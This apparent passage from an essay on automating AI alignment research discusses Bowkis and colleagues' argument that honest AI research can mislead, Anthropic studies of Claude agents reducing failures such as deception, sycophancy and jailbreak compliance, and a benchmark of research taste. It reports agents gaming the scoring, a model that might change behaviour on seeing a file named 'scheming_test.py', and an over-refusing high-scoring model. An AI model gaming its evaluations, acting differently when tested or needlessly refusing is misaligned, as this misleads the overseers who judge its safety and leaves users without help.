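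Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances that they can't test. He expects such advances will be needed on the way to a safe superintelligence, but by then people would have AI help.

A commenter objected that even normal science depends on conceptual insight. The commenter had found two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter suggested that one experiment wasn't measuring what its authors thought. Carlsmith replied that scientists could test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. The commenter answered that people can usually check a flaw that an AI reports in a paper, but can't check its report that nothing is missing.

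Carlsmith thinks other sciences face much the same difficulty, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to overcome it. Until they do, people will have to notice what an AI has left out, and the best researchers are probably much better at this than ordinary ones.

### Misleading results from honest AI

Wentworth and Yudkowsky worry partly about AI systems that might deceive people. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment could fail even if none of the AI systems doing the research is scheming, or secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. In their model of automation, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the new system and uses it to help assess its successor.

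The danger is a convincing assessment that is wrong. Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief for decades. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct such a mistake, because an overconfident assessment can lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

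Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to have more trouble spotting errors in AI research than in human research, partly because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. If training eliminates 75 of those 80 but none of the 20 that reviewers miss, the system makes 25 errors and reviewers catch 5. The work looks far more reliable, but the same 20 errors still get through.

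AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. The paper's example is an AI researcher that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model taking the test might see the name and change its behavior. This mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but models can also pick up on clues that a human reviewer would never think to check. Later, AI systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

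Even if every paper is sound on its own terms, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before reading the papers a company thinks the system is equally likely to be scheming or not. A safe system always produces a favourable result, and a scheming one does so half the time. Ten independent favourable results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system always produces favourable results too. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a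 hundred more favourable papers based on the same theory would leave it there.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace research taste with the many papers AI systems can easily produce. It also complicates Carlsmith's hope that several independent lines of evidence could make a system's safety fairly easy to verify, because somebody would have to establish that the lines were independent. Copies of one model share their training and may share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this would happen, so their argument doesn't show how large the risk is.

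Better human researchers would be only a partial remedy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on these same tasks, and that people would make undetected errors even if they did all the research themselves. They expect it would not be enough for companies to choose and train reviewers more carefully or have them deliberate in a structured way. They want better methods of supervising AI, including ones that can handle correlated evidence, and a better understanding of how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

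Talent could still matter a great deal in a case like the ten papers. Hiring more top reviewers won't help if they all accept the shared theory, but one researcher who discovered that the theory was wrong would do more for safety than the next hundred papers.

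## What tests of AI researchers show

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers and fellows compared AI systems with people on two parts of alignment research. The AI systems were better at finding methods that raise a score but worse at predicting which research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

### Finding methods that raise a score

In April, Wen and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. The weak teacher and strong student were small open models, and the student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each copy of Claude could devise a method, train the student and send the student's answers to a server that returned a score for performance gap recovered (PGR).

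Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 recovers 4.6 of the 20 points, so the student ends up at 64.6%. A PGR of 0.97 takes it to 79.4%.

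The humans had about a seventh as much time as the AI, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours. They were also tuning known methods, while Claude was free to invent new ones.

Some of Claude's methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them (PGR 0.68). A stranger method kept the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples (PGR 0.75). Wen and colleagues could understand these methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. That supports Leike's view that people can review the work of a human-level AI researcher, at least on tasks where results are scored.

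Claude needed little foresight to reach this result. In trial runs, it did much worse when the team had it write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. It did better when it could run a quick experiment and change course, using the feedback for much of what a human researcher would use taste for.

The methods worked less well on other tasks and models. Anthropic reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics problems but 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. It had tried only one idea, with a crude way of measuring the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed.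 But Anthropic warns that the AI researchers tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

### A larger comparison with human researchers

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader test, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The researchers scored each method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five benchmarks, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

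They also paid 28 researchers to develop ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had published on the relevant failure. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. According to the PDF version by Chen and colleagues, the best human idea closed 10% of the distance on jailbreaks and the best AI method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

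The human researchers had only one attempt, though, which put them at a large disadvantage under the scoring method. The score was a geometric mean across benchmarks, so an idea that closes 80% of the distance on one benchmark and 50% on another still scores zero if it fails to improve a third. An agent sees this after a short training run and tries to repair the method, but the human researchers couldn't do that. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. Because the humans had only one attempt, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

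The AI's score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. That would explain more than half of the 14-point lead on sycophancy, but little of the 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

The choice of participants limits what the study can show about exceptional talent more than either problem does. The 28 participants were experienced, but Chen and colleagues note that they may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas given more time and resources. We therefore can't learn from the study how much better the best person would have done than a competent one.

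### Whether the agents needed human ideas

In a comparison of 60 runs, experienced researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. Half the runs started from one human idea each, and in the other half the agents chose their own direction.

The agents still drew on human ideas. Every run began with AI agents surveying the published literature, which people had mostly written. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed an approach that Wei and colleagues had published in 2023. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. When Chen and colleagues ran the sycophancy test without internet access, the agents scored 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it, though a single run of each is weak evidence. Experts' new suggestions may have added little because the agents already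 had the ideas that experts had published. A new idea might be worth much more on a problem where nobody has published a promising approach.

The April study seems to point the other way, because without separate starting points the copies of Claude reached a PGR a little under three times the human baseline, instead of more than four times. In August, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on jailbreaks. Seven teams received five different human ideas, one per agent, seven teams shared a single idea, and seven had none. The teams with five ideas searched more widely at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 methods, and they finished no higher than the others.

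The kind of help may explain the difference. In April the directions were hints, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and the agents had to find their own ideas. In August they received a complete method and had to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. The August agents also ran on a newer model and had the literature survey. Chance may also have affected April's result, since it compared one team of nine with another. Either way, a competent researcher could suggest reweighting the data without being exceptionally talented.

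### What people contributed by choosing the benchmarks

The researchers' choice of benchmarks strongly affected the August results. Chen and colleagues had one team optimize for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is reading. The team's best method closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark, but on two benchmarks not used to develop it, it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three more teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also produced methods that transferred poorly. The methods in the main experiment carried over to new tests because people had decided to score several different benchmarks together.

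People also had to anticipate how a good score could be misleading. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version reached 48 on a combined safety measure, but it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had already set up a check for this, and the best version that passed it scored 22. Without the check, they would have picked the higher-scoring but less useful version. Some agents in both studies also gamed the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

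With suitable measures, the agents could do work close to what a company needs. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on a simulated audit of ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is better evidence of practical value than April's attempt on Sonnet 4, but the agent was scored on the same audit it was optimizing for, and that audit covered only those ten failures. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves an automated researcher with nothing to optimize.

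### Choosing between research proposals

The TASTE benchmark tests how well models judge research proposals, a skill that raising a score doesn't require. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. For each pair, a model has to predict which proposal the researcher preferred.

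Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people. Baig and colleagues put the margin of error for each model at roughly 10 points either way because the test had only 92 pairs. Picking the best of 19 adds to the uncertainty, because the highest score would average about 60% even if all the models were guessing independently.

There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions to concentrate on the research itself. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and people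 may therefore be easy to close.

General ability didn't guarantee a good score. Claude Opus 5, the newest model tested, scored 51%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Both came out in July 2026, so these figures may understate what the latest models can do.

Before discussion and filtering, the human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and to 77% when the pairs also had a wide gap in scores. In 17% of the disagreements, somebody had simply misread the proposal. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

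TASTE is a poor test of exceptional taste because it rewards agreement with other researchers. A person who saw promise in ideas that everyone else dismissed would score badly, even if the ideas later succeeded. One researcher also supplied the preferred answers for 38 of the 92 pairs. Low agreement could mean that a few people have much better taste than the rest, or that nobody can tell much from a short proposal. To find out which, somebody would have to carry out the proposals and see whose favourites worked.

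In a small earlier test, in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a selection round for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. Of the 74 proposals, one of theirs came 37th, in the middle of the field, and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The team, three people who work on safety research, had picked these two as the best of 40 and didn't foresee that one would come last.

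### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

Experiments like these give an AI a well-defined problem. OpenAI's September figures describe ordinary work, but they cover the company's whole research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff, rather than alignment research alone. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the total time worked by humans. Running time is a loose guide to progress, since an agent can spend a day on an unnecessary experiment.

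High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced, even as the use of agents grew for every kind of research work. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. But a decision takes far fewer words than a program, so planning's share would probably stay small even if agents made many decisions.

Over six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The implications for talent depend on what kind of help they gave. Most colleagues could tell an agent where to find a missing file, but it may take a very good researcher to notice that an agent's experiment doesn't address the research question.

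Some expert help is already less in demand. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Staff report that agents are very good at fixing these problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could work on other improvements. Meanwhile, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and those in the top tenth more than $7,000. If the heavy users also get much more done, agents are widening the gap between researchers, as the hiring managers interviewed for MATS had noticed among engineers. OpenAI's spending figures don't show whether this is happening, because a researcher can spend heavily on AI without getting more done.

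### What mathematics adds

If alignment lacks a deep insight, as some people think, doubts that an AI could find it are hard to defend after the past six months in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in that time, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

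AI did more than search for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI can also produce ideas cheaply. In August, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems using about $2,000 of computation in total, according to a company estimate cited in thezvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

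But mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely. In much of alignment, as Africa argues, finding the right statement of the problem is the hard part. Mathematicians can also tell when an AI has succeeded. Astra put its arguments into a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. When people have to check an argument themselves, corrections can still come quickly. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October, then withdrew three and revised 14 within a day.

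Alignment researchers can sometimes arrange a check like this. Wen and colleagues could calculate a PGR because they had the correct answers, which they hid from Claude. Nobody has the correct answers to questions that only a superhuman system can answer, so people must rely on the kind of indirect evidence in which Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to go unnoticed. If an AI proved a theorem that a certain training method always produces an honest model, and a computer confirmed every line, somebody would still have to judge whether the theorem defines honesty correctly and whether its assumptions hold for the model that a company is about to release.
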